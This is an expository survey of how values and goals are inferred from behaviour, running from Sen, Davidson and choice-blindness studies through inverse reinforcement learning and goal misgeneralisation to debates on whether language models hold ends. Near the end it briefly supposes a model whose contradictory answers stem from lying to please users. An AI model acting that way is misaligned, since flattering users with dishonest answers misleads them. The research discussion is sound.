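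Going without the apple could also express a dislike of apples, or a boycott of the farm that grew them. The boycott would be an example of what Sen called commitment, in which people choose an option they expect to leave them worse off than another would. On other evenings, the guest who dislikes apples would leave even a full bowl untouched, while the boycotter would refuse a whole crate from that farm but happily eat an apple from another.

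Feelings can also help to separate the motives. In a story Sen tells, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy takes the large apple, and the second protests that this is unfair. Asked which he would have taken, the second boy says the small one, so the first asks why he is complaining, since he has it. Sen points out that if the second boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he lost nothing when his friend took the large one. His anger suggests that he was thinking of what good manners required and expected the same from his friend.

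Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that motivates the choice, not in how well off the person expects to be. This seems right, because people sometimes enjoy keeping their commitments. Someone who boycotts a farm out of commitment may also feel pleased about doing so. The distinction also makes it even harder to tell from a record of choices whether someone acted from sympathy or commitment.

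### One act, three beliefs

Economists can usually assume that a shopper knows what she is buying. Elsewhere, what an act shows about someone's ends depends heavily on what she believes. Suppose Mara empties a tub of pale grey powder into the river one evening.

| What she believes the powder is | What she is probably trying to do | What would have stopped her |
|---|---|---|
| Limestone, which makes acid water safer for fish | Protect the fish | A test showing that the water isn't acid |
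| Poison | Kill the fish | News that the fish are already dead |
| Her grandfather's ashes | Carry out his last wish | Learning that he wanted to be scattered at sea |

Beliefs also affect how strong an end appears to be. Suppose Mara pays £10 for a treatment that might save the fish. If she cares only about the expected result, she will pay when p × v is more than 10, where p is how likely she thinks the treatment is to work and v is what saving the fish is worth to her in pounds. If she thinks it has a 50% chance, v must be more than £20, but if she thinks it has a 1% chance, v must be more than £1,000. Someone who saw only the payment couldn't tell whether she wanted to save the fish a little or a lot.

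Several philosophers concluded that we have to work out a person's beliefs and desires together. Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a stranger whose language nobody had translated. We can't tell what the stranger means by a sentence without knowing what he believes, and it is hard to find out what he believes without understanding his sentences. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, and looks for an interpretation that fits this assumption.

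In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should make sense of his conduct and be roughly those we would have had in his place. If Karl's teachers misled him, for example, we should expect him to share their mistakes. Mara has looked after the river for years and the tub has "limestone" printed on it, so by this standard she is almost certainly trying to protect the fish.

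Lewis believed that if all the known principles allowed two perfect but conflicting interpretations of Karl, this would show only that there were more principles to find. He did not offer a proof, and machine learning researchers have since proved that, without assumptions about how an agent chooses, its behaviour can be consistent with different goals.

Daniel Dennett said that people take the intentional stance when they treat something as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He thought that anything whose behaviour they can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. Philosophers often count Davidson as an interpretationist too, and Lewis with more reservations.

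An interpreter could explain any sequence of acts by giving the agent a new desire each time, but this would predict nothing. A lasting end helps with prediction, so interpreters have good reason to look for one, but they may find one that isn't there. For example, if a student comes home with new ideals every couple of months, a charitable uncle might think she is patiently working out a single philosophy. He could test this by using that philosophy to predict what she will do, such as what she will eat at Christmas, and seeing whether he is right.

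Even a successful interpretation may not show what someone values. We can predict very well what Frankfurt's unwilling addict will do by attributing to him a desire for the drug, but this doesn't show that he hates his addiction. We would probably have to ask him to find that out.

### Explaining a choice one never made

Asking people about their motives assumes that they know what their motives are. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this assumption in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

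The researchers left out two people who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. In later interviews, the researchers let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the switched photographs, which raised the total to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing switches when the pairs looked less alike, but they did better with unlimited time to choose than with two or five seconds. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

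Their explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman.

In his thesis *Choice Blindness*, Johansson (2006) took these results to support Dennett's view that beliefs and desires are tools for prediction and not things in the brain. The results seem too weak to show this. People may have had a definite preference and not checked what the experimenter handed them, as they might not check their change in a shop. The person who praised the missing smile had clearly kept something from the original choice.

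The 2005 experiment may also have overcounted the people who failed to notice, because it relied on them to speak up. Someone who sees the wrong face may doubt her own memory or be too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened on switched trials whether or not they reported the switch, and they often failed to report switches they had noticed.

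This doesn't show that everyone in the 2005 study noticed the switches too. Grassi and colleagues switched eight pictures instead of three and gave people five seconds to look before they had to explain, which probably made the switches easier to catch. A widened pupil also shows only that something registered; the person may not have known what it was. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina by Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), people were less confident about switched answers even when they didn't detect the switch. But the timing of the measurement clearly matters. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about one adolescent in ten detected a switch at the time, and more than half did according to a measure taken afterwards.

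Whatever people noticed, many gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen, so those can't have been their motivating reasons. A fluent, sincere-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence of why someone acted on a particular occasion.

The implications for valuing are less clear, because few people have a lasting attitude to a stranger's photograph. Moral opinions are a better test. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In Argentina, however, Rieznik and colleagues found that some political decisions were very hard to manipulate, and that reversing people's answers didn't change how they intended to vote.

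A study in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, followed people for longer. Participants noticed 16.9% of the switches at the time, much as in Sweden. For some minutes afterwards, their preferences shifted towards the faces they had supposedly chosen, but the shift was gone when the researchers tested them days or weeks later. Explaining a choice may briefly create the preference that people seem to be describing.

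Bratman and Scheffler both connect valuing with the reasons people use when they deliberate, whereas these experiments concern the reasons people give afterwards. Mara could value the river and still be wrong about why she went there last Saturday, when she was mainly avoiding her tax return. Her words are better evidence of what she values if she says before a decision which reasons will count, says much the same months later in a different mood, and then acts on them. If she says in January that the kingfishers matter to her, and in April moves the volunteers' path away from a nest, she is very unlikely to have made up the reason on the spot.

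### Barak and Abby

People sometimes still say they value something after their conduct has changed. Jahn and Beck describe Barak, who for years is a good partner to Abby. He works through their quarrels, shares her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then trouble at work, lost friendships and poor health wear him down. At first he grows forgetful and less responsive, and they talk it over and are confident they will get through it. Later he becomes severely depressed and loses almost all the dispositions that go with valuing a partnership, but he still says, sincerely, that he values theirs.

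On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, to value something is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. These dispositions constitute valuing and are not evidence of some further state. On this account, Barak no longer values the partnership once he has lost nearly all of them, whatever he says.

On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. This state normally causes the dispositions but can exist without them, as an infection can occur without the fever it normally causes. So Barak's coldness is only evidence that he has stopped valuing the partnership, and his sincere statement is evidence that he hasn't. Smith's belief and Lewis's second-order desire fit most naturally into this account. Scheffler's four conditions could fit either account, because he says only that valuing "involves" them.

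The accounts also differ about the earlier period, when Barak was forgetful but still trying. A layer theorist would probably say that he valued the partnership. A surface theorist may have no definite answer, since nobody can say exactly how many dispositions are enough, but this may be an advantage. Jahn and Beck describe a similar case, a teacher who says that girls are as good at maths as boys but keeps overestimating the boys. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear answer to whether she believes what she says. His opponents suggest that she has two conflicting beliefs stored in her mind, one guiding what she says and the other how she treats her pupils.

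A critic of the surface account could say that Barak's depression only masks his dispositions, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Jahn and Beck reply that he may well be disposed to respond to Abby's needs when he isn't depressed, but valuing depends on whether he is disposed to respond to them at all. Similarly, rubber shatters instead of stretching at very low temperatures, and we can say that it isn't elastic then, even though it will be again when it warms up.

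Suppose Barak recovers by spring and is as attentive as ever. On the layer account, he may have valued the partnership all winter, while on the surface account he stopped valuing it and then started again. Both sides can agree that something in his mind lasted through the winter and made his recovery possible, so further facts about Barak seem unlikely to settle whether he valued the partnership in January.

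Jahn and Beck think that the choice between the layer and surface accounts depends largely on what we want to use the concept of valuing for. The layer account could explain behaviour more deeply. The surface account is more useful for predicting how people will treat us, and it encourages people to examine their own conduct before they claim to value something. Jahn and Beck note that this could be awkward for someone who adopts the surface account because she values self-examination, since she might apply it to herself and discover that she doesn't value it.

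The surface account is most convincing about a healthy man who neglects his partner for years and insists that he values her deep down. Barak is different because we know what went wrong, when, and what he was like before. If his old responses came back as soon as the depression lifted, without his having to get to know Abby again, we would have good reason to say his attachment had lasted. If they never came back, his statements in January would look more like loyalty to a memory, or guilt.

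### Whose preferences count as welfare

This disagreement has practical consequences in economics. Economists usually measure people's welfare by how far they get what they prefer, but preferences often vary with details that seem irrelevant. A man might take cake when it is at the front of the canteen counter, and fruit when the fruit is there instead, so his choices don't reveal which he prefers. Many behavioural economists would try to purify his preferences by working out what he would choose if the display didn't influence him.

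Jahn and Beck argue that most of this work takes the layer account for granted. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden had described the work as a search for an inner rational agent, who has consistent preferences but is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They objected that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Johanna Thoma replied that economists can do without one. On her view, people form preferences from more basic desires, which may be too vague to settle every choice. The man may want both pleasure and health without an exact view of how they compare. Economists would then have to accept that they can't always say which option is better for him. Jahn and Beck think even this reply relies on the layer account, because it treats desires as inputs to a mental process that produces preferences.

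They suggest an alternative based on the surface account, drawing on Daniel Hausman's idea that purifying preferences means asking what people would value if they were more coherent. If the man plans healthy meals, is proud when he sticks to them and is annoyed with himself after eating the cake, then choosing fruit fits his other dispositions better than choosing cake. An economist can say this without assuming that the man has a hidden ranking of desserts.

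This approach needs far more information than Samuelson's, because purchase records don't show whether someone feels pride or annoyance. Some people's dispositions may also be too evenly divided to support any answer. In Barak's case, the surface account implies that he doesn't value the partnership while he is depressed. An economist who measured his welfare by his present values would therefore count the end of the partnership as little or no loss to him, even though he might be devastated when he recovered. Including values that Barak is likely to regain seems sensible, but his present dispositions would then no longer settle what is good for him.

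### The options people consider

To infer a preference from a choice, an economist needs to know what the person was choosing between. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values also show in how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. But she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset, and when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy instead, she might have chosen a different lunch.

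Aronowitz contrasts people with a simple program built to get through hedge mazes. The designer starts with the program's goal and chooses whatever map serves it best, so the map reflects only the goal. It can leave out the height of the hedges, for example, which a program for trimming them would need. The way people divide up the world has other sources, including language and old habits. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages describe movement. Aronowitz concludes that the way people divide up their options can carry values missing from their current explicit aims, and that these latent values are part of what they value, so she would call Masha ambivalent.

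Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only single or double panes, and chooses double because they are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would make far more difference, but it doesn't occur to him to ask about one. If he regularly overlooks what matters to birds, Aronowitz would say that he cares about them in one way but not in another. This is plausible, since people who care about something usually notice what affects it, but a single oversight would show much less about whether he cares.

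Masha's case is less clear. If she would be glad to stop thinking about meat and dairy, and feels nothing when she mixes them, her question may be only a habit, like that of the man who picked up cans on the towpath. It would be more than a habit if she felt uneasy over a cheeseburger, or missed the old divisions once they had faded. Someone who knew only what she ordered couldn't tell which was true, because a plate of pasta looks the same whether she chose it over beef or over something spicier.

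## Recovering goals from behaviour by machine learning: 2000 to 2026

A computer program given only a list of Masha's lunches couldn't determine which was true either. But since 2000, machine learning researchers have been writing programs that infer goals from behaviour, and have worked out fairly precisely when this is possible.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program using a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Training adjusts the program's decision rule, which sets how likely it is to take each action, so that it earns a higher total. (Researchers call this rule a "policy", but it need not involve anything like Bratman's policies about reasons.) Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain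 it. They thought it could help programs learn skills from examples and help scientists find out what a natural system is trying to achieve.

### Why many rewards fit

An observer who knows exactly what a perfectly rational agent would do in every situation still can't work out its reward function. If every action earns the same reward, whatever the agent does is optimal. A constant reward therefore fits Mara's morning at the river as well as it would fit a morning in bed. A reward function that gives her a point for each action she actually takes and nothing for any other would also fit her morning at the river.

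Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the constant reward, but it is only a rule of thumb, since the behaviour may beat the alternatives only narrowly when judged by the agent's real goal.

A wrong reward function can be good enough for imitating an agent in familiar circumstances. To predict what the agent will do when circumstances change, an observer needs the right one, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out. They studied an agent that chooses noisily, usually taking the better option but sometimes a worse one, especially when there is little between them. A constant reward no longer fits, unless the agent takes every action equally often. But many other rewards do, and all of them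 have this form:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, a, s′ | The agent's situation, the action it takes, and the situation it is in next |
| r(s,a) | The reward for taking action a in situation s |
| π(a\|s) | The probability that the agent takes action a in situation s |
| log | The natural logarithm |
| λ | How noisy the agent's choices are; near 0, it almost always takes the best option |
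| v(s) | How good it is for the agent to be in situation s, counting everything it can expect from then on |
| γ | How much a reward one step later counts compared with one now, from 0 to just under 1 |
| E[v(s′)\|s,a] | The average of v over the situations that the action might lead to |

The difficulty is that any choice of numbers for v gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour, even if the observer knows everything else on the right-hand side.

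In this invented example, Mara is always either at home or at the river, and every hour she chooses where to be next. Wherever she is, she chooses the river 80% of the time. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5. The table gives two sets of rewards, either of which would make her behave this way.

| Mara's choice | Reward if v is 0 in both places | Reward if v is 0 at home and 4 at the river |
|---|---|---|
| At home, set out for the river | −0.22 | −2.22 |
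| At home, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| At the river, stay | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| At the river, go home | −1.61 | 2.39 |

Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same number to every reward would not change her choices. With the first set of rewards, she likes setting out for the river more than staying at home. With the second, setting out is a chore, but she does it because anything she does at the river is so rewarding. Cao and colleagues note that many methods tacitly assume rewards of the first kind, treating people as if they looked no further than the next reward.

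### When the path floods

Now a flood closes the path. Mara knows that whichever option she picks at home, she will still be there an hour later. Her choice no longer affects her future, so only the immediate rewards count. She will still set out 80% of the time if the first set of rewards is right, perhaps because she likes the walk, but only about 35% of the time if the second is right.

An observer can work out how much higher v is at the river than at home by comparing her choices before and after the flood. The formula then gives all her rewards, up to a constant added to every one. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough in general, provided they differ in a way that separates immediate rewards from future prospects. A change in how heavily the agent discounts the future can sometimes replace the change in environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*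 (2026) extends this kind of analysis of a single environment to much more general settings. In these settings too, behaviour does not determine the rewards for situations that the agent never reaches.

Like Samuelson's method, this one assumes that the agent's goals stay the same. It offers a partial check on that assumption, because sometimes no reward function fits both sets of choices. In that case Mara's goal may have changed, or she may never have heard about the flood.

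### The Mara who wants a filthy river

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its rewards. Nobody knows this exactly for people, who forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational someone is. They described a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns rewards into a decision rule. They proved that any reward function is consistent with a person's behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner.

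A rational Mara who wants a clean river would behave exactly like a second Mara who wants a filthy one but always picks the worst way of getting it. Both would spend Saturday clearing rubbish and write to the council in March. If p is a planner that turns a reward function R into behaviour, then −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The pair (−p, −R) therefore yields the same behaviour as (p, R). Watching the two Maras in new environments would not tell them apart, because they would act alike in all of them. Nor would asking them, since the second Mara, wanting people to know that she hates the river, would say she loves it.

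Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the rewards. Turning the first Mara into the second takes little more than two minus signs, so the programs are almost the same length. Some absurd explanations are probably even shorter than the true one. For example, Mara may get a point for whatever she does and think only about the next point. That explanation adds very little to a record of her behaviour, whereas a realistic one would have to specify all her biases. These arguments depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one with a very short name for any explanation they liked. The claim that the true explanation is more complex is a conjecture.

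People often agree about what someone else's aims are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people did not learn them from observation. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind.

A philosopher could object that the second Mara does not really want a filthy river, since she is never disposed to do what she believes would make it filthy. This seems a good reply to the extreme case, but it does not settle more ordinary ones. An observer of someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict still has to decide how much of his conduct to count as failure.

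### What behaviour leaves out

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that if an observer already knows the goal, the agent's choices can reveal its beliefs about the world. Suppose a doctor wants to cure patients, and which of two treatments works depends on a hidden condition. An experimenter could vary how common the condition is, see when the doctor switches treatments, and work out from this how effective the doctor thinks each treatment is. But without further assumptions, an observer cannot recover both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in a new environment, even if an accurate model of the world guides it.

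Many values also never show in behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had to act on this preference, yet anyone can guess that a stranger has it, because a scorpion would threaten the stranger's health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that programs infer values from other values in the same way. He also describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A program might conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding, when she wants it only to avoid flu. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, entirely because it makes flu less likely.

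This should work well for things people want as means, but it is less promising for attachments to particular things. Mara's wish for good health does not explain why she cares about this river rather than the one in the next valley, so a program would probably have to learn that from her.

### Five Saturdays

With some ordinary assumptions in place, an observer can still learn a lot from a few well-chosen observations. The numbers here are again invented. Jonas wonders whether Mara has a standing end of looking after the river, and at first he thinks it as likely as not. If she has, he expects her to help on any given Saturday with probability 0.9. If she hasn't, he thinks it a matter of chance, with probability 0.5. After she helps once, the probability that she has the standing end is

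0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

After five independent Saturdays, it is

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 0.95.

If Mara signed up for all five Saturdays at once because she was in a good mood, her choices were not independent. Jonas has seen the result of a single decision, and he should stay much closer to 0.64.

His choice of alternatives also matters. Suppose all five outings were with friends, and Jonas now wonders whether Mara loves the river or the company. Either motive would lead her to come with probability 0.9, so the five outings leave him at even odds, and fifty more would not help. One Saturday, everyone else is away. She will go with probability 0.9 if she loves the river, but only 0.1 if she loves the company. If she goes alone, the probability that she loves the river rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

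### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known video game experiment had a similar ambiguity built into it. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

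They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The rewards were correct, but getting the coin and going right always coincided during training, so an observer could not have told from the program's record which it was pursuing. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the program became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere in the level.

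Langosco and colleagues also tested what the program was pursuing instead of the coin. To check whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level, they let it pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the program that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was in view. Since one part of the program had learned to go right and another had learned to rate the wall highly, it is awkward to speak of the program's goal as a single thing.

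The program sometimes picked up the coin in the moved-coin levels, but some of those pickups may have been accidental. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar program and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that always moved or jumped to the right. The trained program's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers also built a program that formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for and used one piece of human feedback to choose between them. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This program had trained on levels with moved coins, although without receiving a score on them, so the comparison with the standard program is not quite even.

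Later work has tried to prevent such failures without knowing in advance which goals a program might confuse. Standard training maximises a program's average score, so rare levels where the coin is elsewhere have little effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a program to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. An ideal version of this method prevents the problem in theory, but in experiments the method made the problem less common without always removing it.

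Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens to goals over a longer training history. They trained 108 small agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Most learned to find one object and then trained on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first. The agents chose fairly consistently, although training had always involved a single target. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

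The agents also kept some of their old preferences. An agent that had first learned to find crosses might still favour them after its second round of training, even if crosses no longer earned it any reward. In this limited sense, its preferences were stable across contexts and over time, so an agent's latest task can be a poor guide to what it will pursue next. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents counted anything as a reason, and their persistence may be more like that of the man who picked up cans on the towpath.

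### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Some researchers try to measure how goal-directed a system is. One method is to assume the system is pursuing a certain goal as well as it can, and see how accurately this predicts its decisions. If a mouse in a maze keeps turning towards the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its turns well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible.

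One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always add another detail. Another is that the models become unmanageable when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and one turns away from it, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing.

Langosco and colleagues' method of identifying goals depended on their list of possible goals. In a simple grid, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent with a goal rather than a device without one. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the wrong square and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. But the list contained only particular squares, so it had no suitable goal for an agent trying to stay away from the walls.

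A defender of objective goals can accept that the observer chooses which goals to compare, but insist that the agent's behaviour decides between them. Jonas chose to compare love of the river with love of company, but he didn't control whether Mara turned up alone. Experiments can also settle many questions about how specific a goal is. An experimenter can swap the cheddar for brie, and Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. Some questions may have no answer, because Mara may never have settled whether she cares about the whole river or only her own stretch of it. There could still be a fact about whether she cares about the river more than a day's pay.

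Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations and observe, among other things, how persistent the agents are. The defender could reply that persistence under changing conditions is a large part of what people mean by having a goal.

The defender could also look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its internal settings. The program did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a universal goal detector, but researchers may be able to learn how one particular system works without a method that works for all of them.

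In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square one step at a time. They trained a small program called a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's mistakes therefore look like sensible attempts to reach the goal based on a false picture of the grid.

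With only four possible moves, some of these matches are probably coincidences. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe picks up. Altering the model's activity in a single layer did not change its choices, and the researchers had to alter all the layers at once to have an effect. They had also given the model its goal in the prompt, so the experiment tested only how it pursued a goal on one occasion.

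## Whether language models can hold ends: the dispute since 2024

GPT-OSS-20B headed for its square because researchers had told it to. Since 2024, philosophers have argued about whether a model like this could have ends of its own, and whether those ends could outlast its instructions. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, picks one, and repeats this with the longer text. Its makers train it to predict human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly. They don't write a list of ends into it, so people have to infer its ends.

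### Representing the world and acting in it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein divide the problem into whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act. On nearly every theory, having a desire involves some combination of such states and dispositions.

They conclude that models represent the world. Some of their evidence comes from a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe trained on the model's internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played just as well after openings left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

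They leave the question about dispositions open. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, can divide a large job into parts, write and test the code, and change their plan when a test fails. There are three reasons to doubt that such an agent holds its goal as an end of its own, although it is natural to say that it wants the program to work. A user sets the goal, each session typically starts with no memory of the last, and training may have left the agent with a patchwork of tendencies. The first reason seems the least important, since going to the river could become Mara's own end even if Jonas gave her the idea. It matters more whether she would keep going there after he stopped asking.

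Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have desires. A slight change in the wording of a question can greatly change how a model behaves, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation produces a new agent, so the agent that plays chess with a user on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry another agent wrote on Monday. This would remove the instability, but each agent would then have its end for only one conversation. Mara also wants to win at chess for only an evening, but she continues to exist after that and can want other things.

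The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains why the answers vary. The model's contradictions would then be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. A courtier who agrees with everyone may have a very stable goal. But this hypothesis, like the charitable uncle's theory about the student's changing ideals, needs to make predictions that could fail. If a model keeps refusing a request while the user gets angrier, pleasing that user is probably not its only goal.

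Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for philosophers who identify desires with internal states, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside will be enough. They distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose, as Millgram's lecturer accepts that a student is innocent. Both states can guide what someone says, so a probe might not distinguish them. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see what the person still takes for granted.

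The same seems true of ends. An internal state that steers a model towards finishing a report may depend entirely on the user's request, and a researcher would have to withdraw the request to find out. Friedman and Duede also list Bratman's conditions for intention, which include some resistance to reconsideration. An agent can show this resistance only when it has an occasion to reconsider.

### The Valentine's Day party

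Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *AI Wellbeing* that a language model by itself can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. They argue that language agents, which combine a model with stored memories and a planning routine, can do both, and that most theories of desire imply that these agents have desires.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town. Each resident has a written backstory and a file that records its observations in English. The resident uses a language model to pick out important memories, draw conclusions about its values and relationships, and plan the next day. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident met everyone in town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

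If desiring something means being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, this agent seems to have wanted a party. An interpretationist would agree, because little besides the party connects all those conversations. Philosophers who require an internal representation can point to the sentence in the agent's file, which has a meaning and helps cause the agent's actions. The main exceptions are theories that tie desire to pleasure or other conscious experience, which the agent may not have.

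This is better evidence of a lasting end than a single conversation, since the agent pursued the party over time and in dealings with different people. It is less clear how firmly the agent held that end. If someone had deleted the sentence before the agent spoke to anyone, the plan would probably have disappeared. A week later, the plan might have survived the deletion, because the file would also have contained invitations, replies and half-finished arrangements. Mara's attachment to the river is similarly hard to remove because so many of her memories and habits support it.

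An agent can also want a party without valuing it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a distinction between being disposed to get something and finding it appealing. Quinn's compulsive radio man, for example, is disposed to turn on radios but finds nothing appealing about doing so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might find an action appealing if it chose the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. This could explain why sending invitations appealed to the agent, but not why the party did, because the party was the goal from which its reasoning started.

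### Whether a model means what it says

Some writers compare language models to libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think this comparison can explain a lot, including how a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from human writing. The comparison has more trouble explaining new names. When they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a name for him, it described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the model can't have copied that use of it from anyone. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone by it, so the example is some evidence that models have intentions.

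Interpretationists can readily accept this if such intentions explain the model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to work out. Saying that a woman wants coffee helps us predict that she will buy some and that she won't want more after several cups, whereas saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall. A language model's answers, too, are often much easier to predict from its apparent beliefs than from its billions of parameters.

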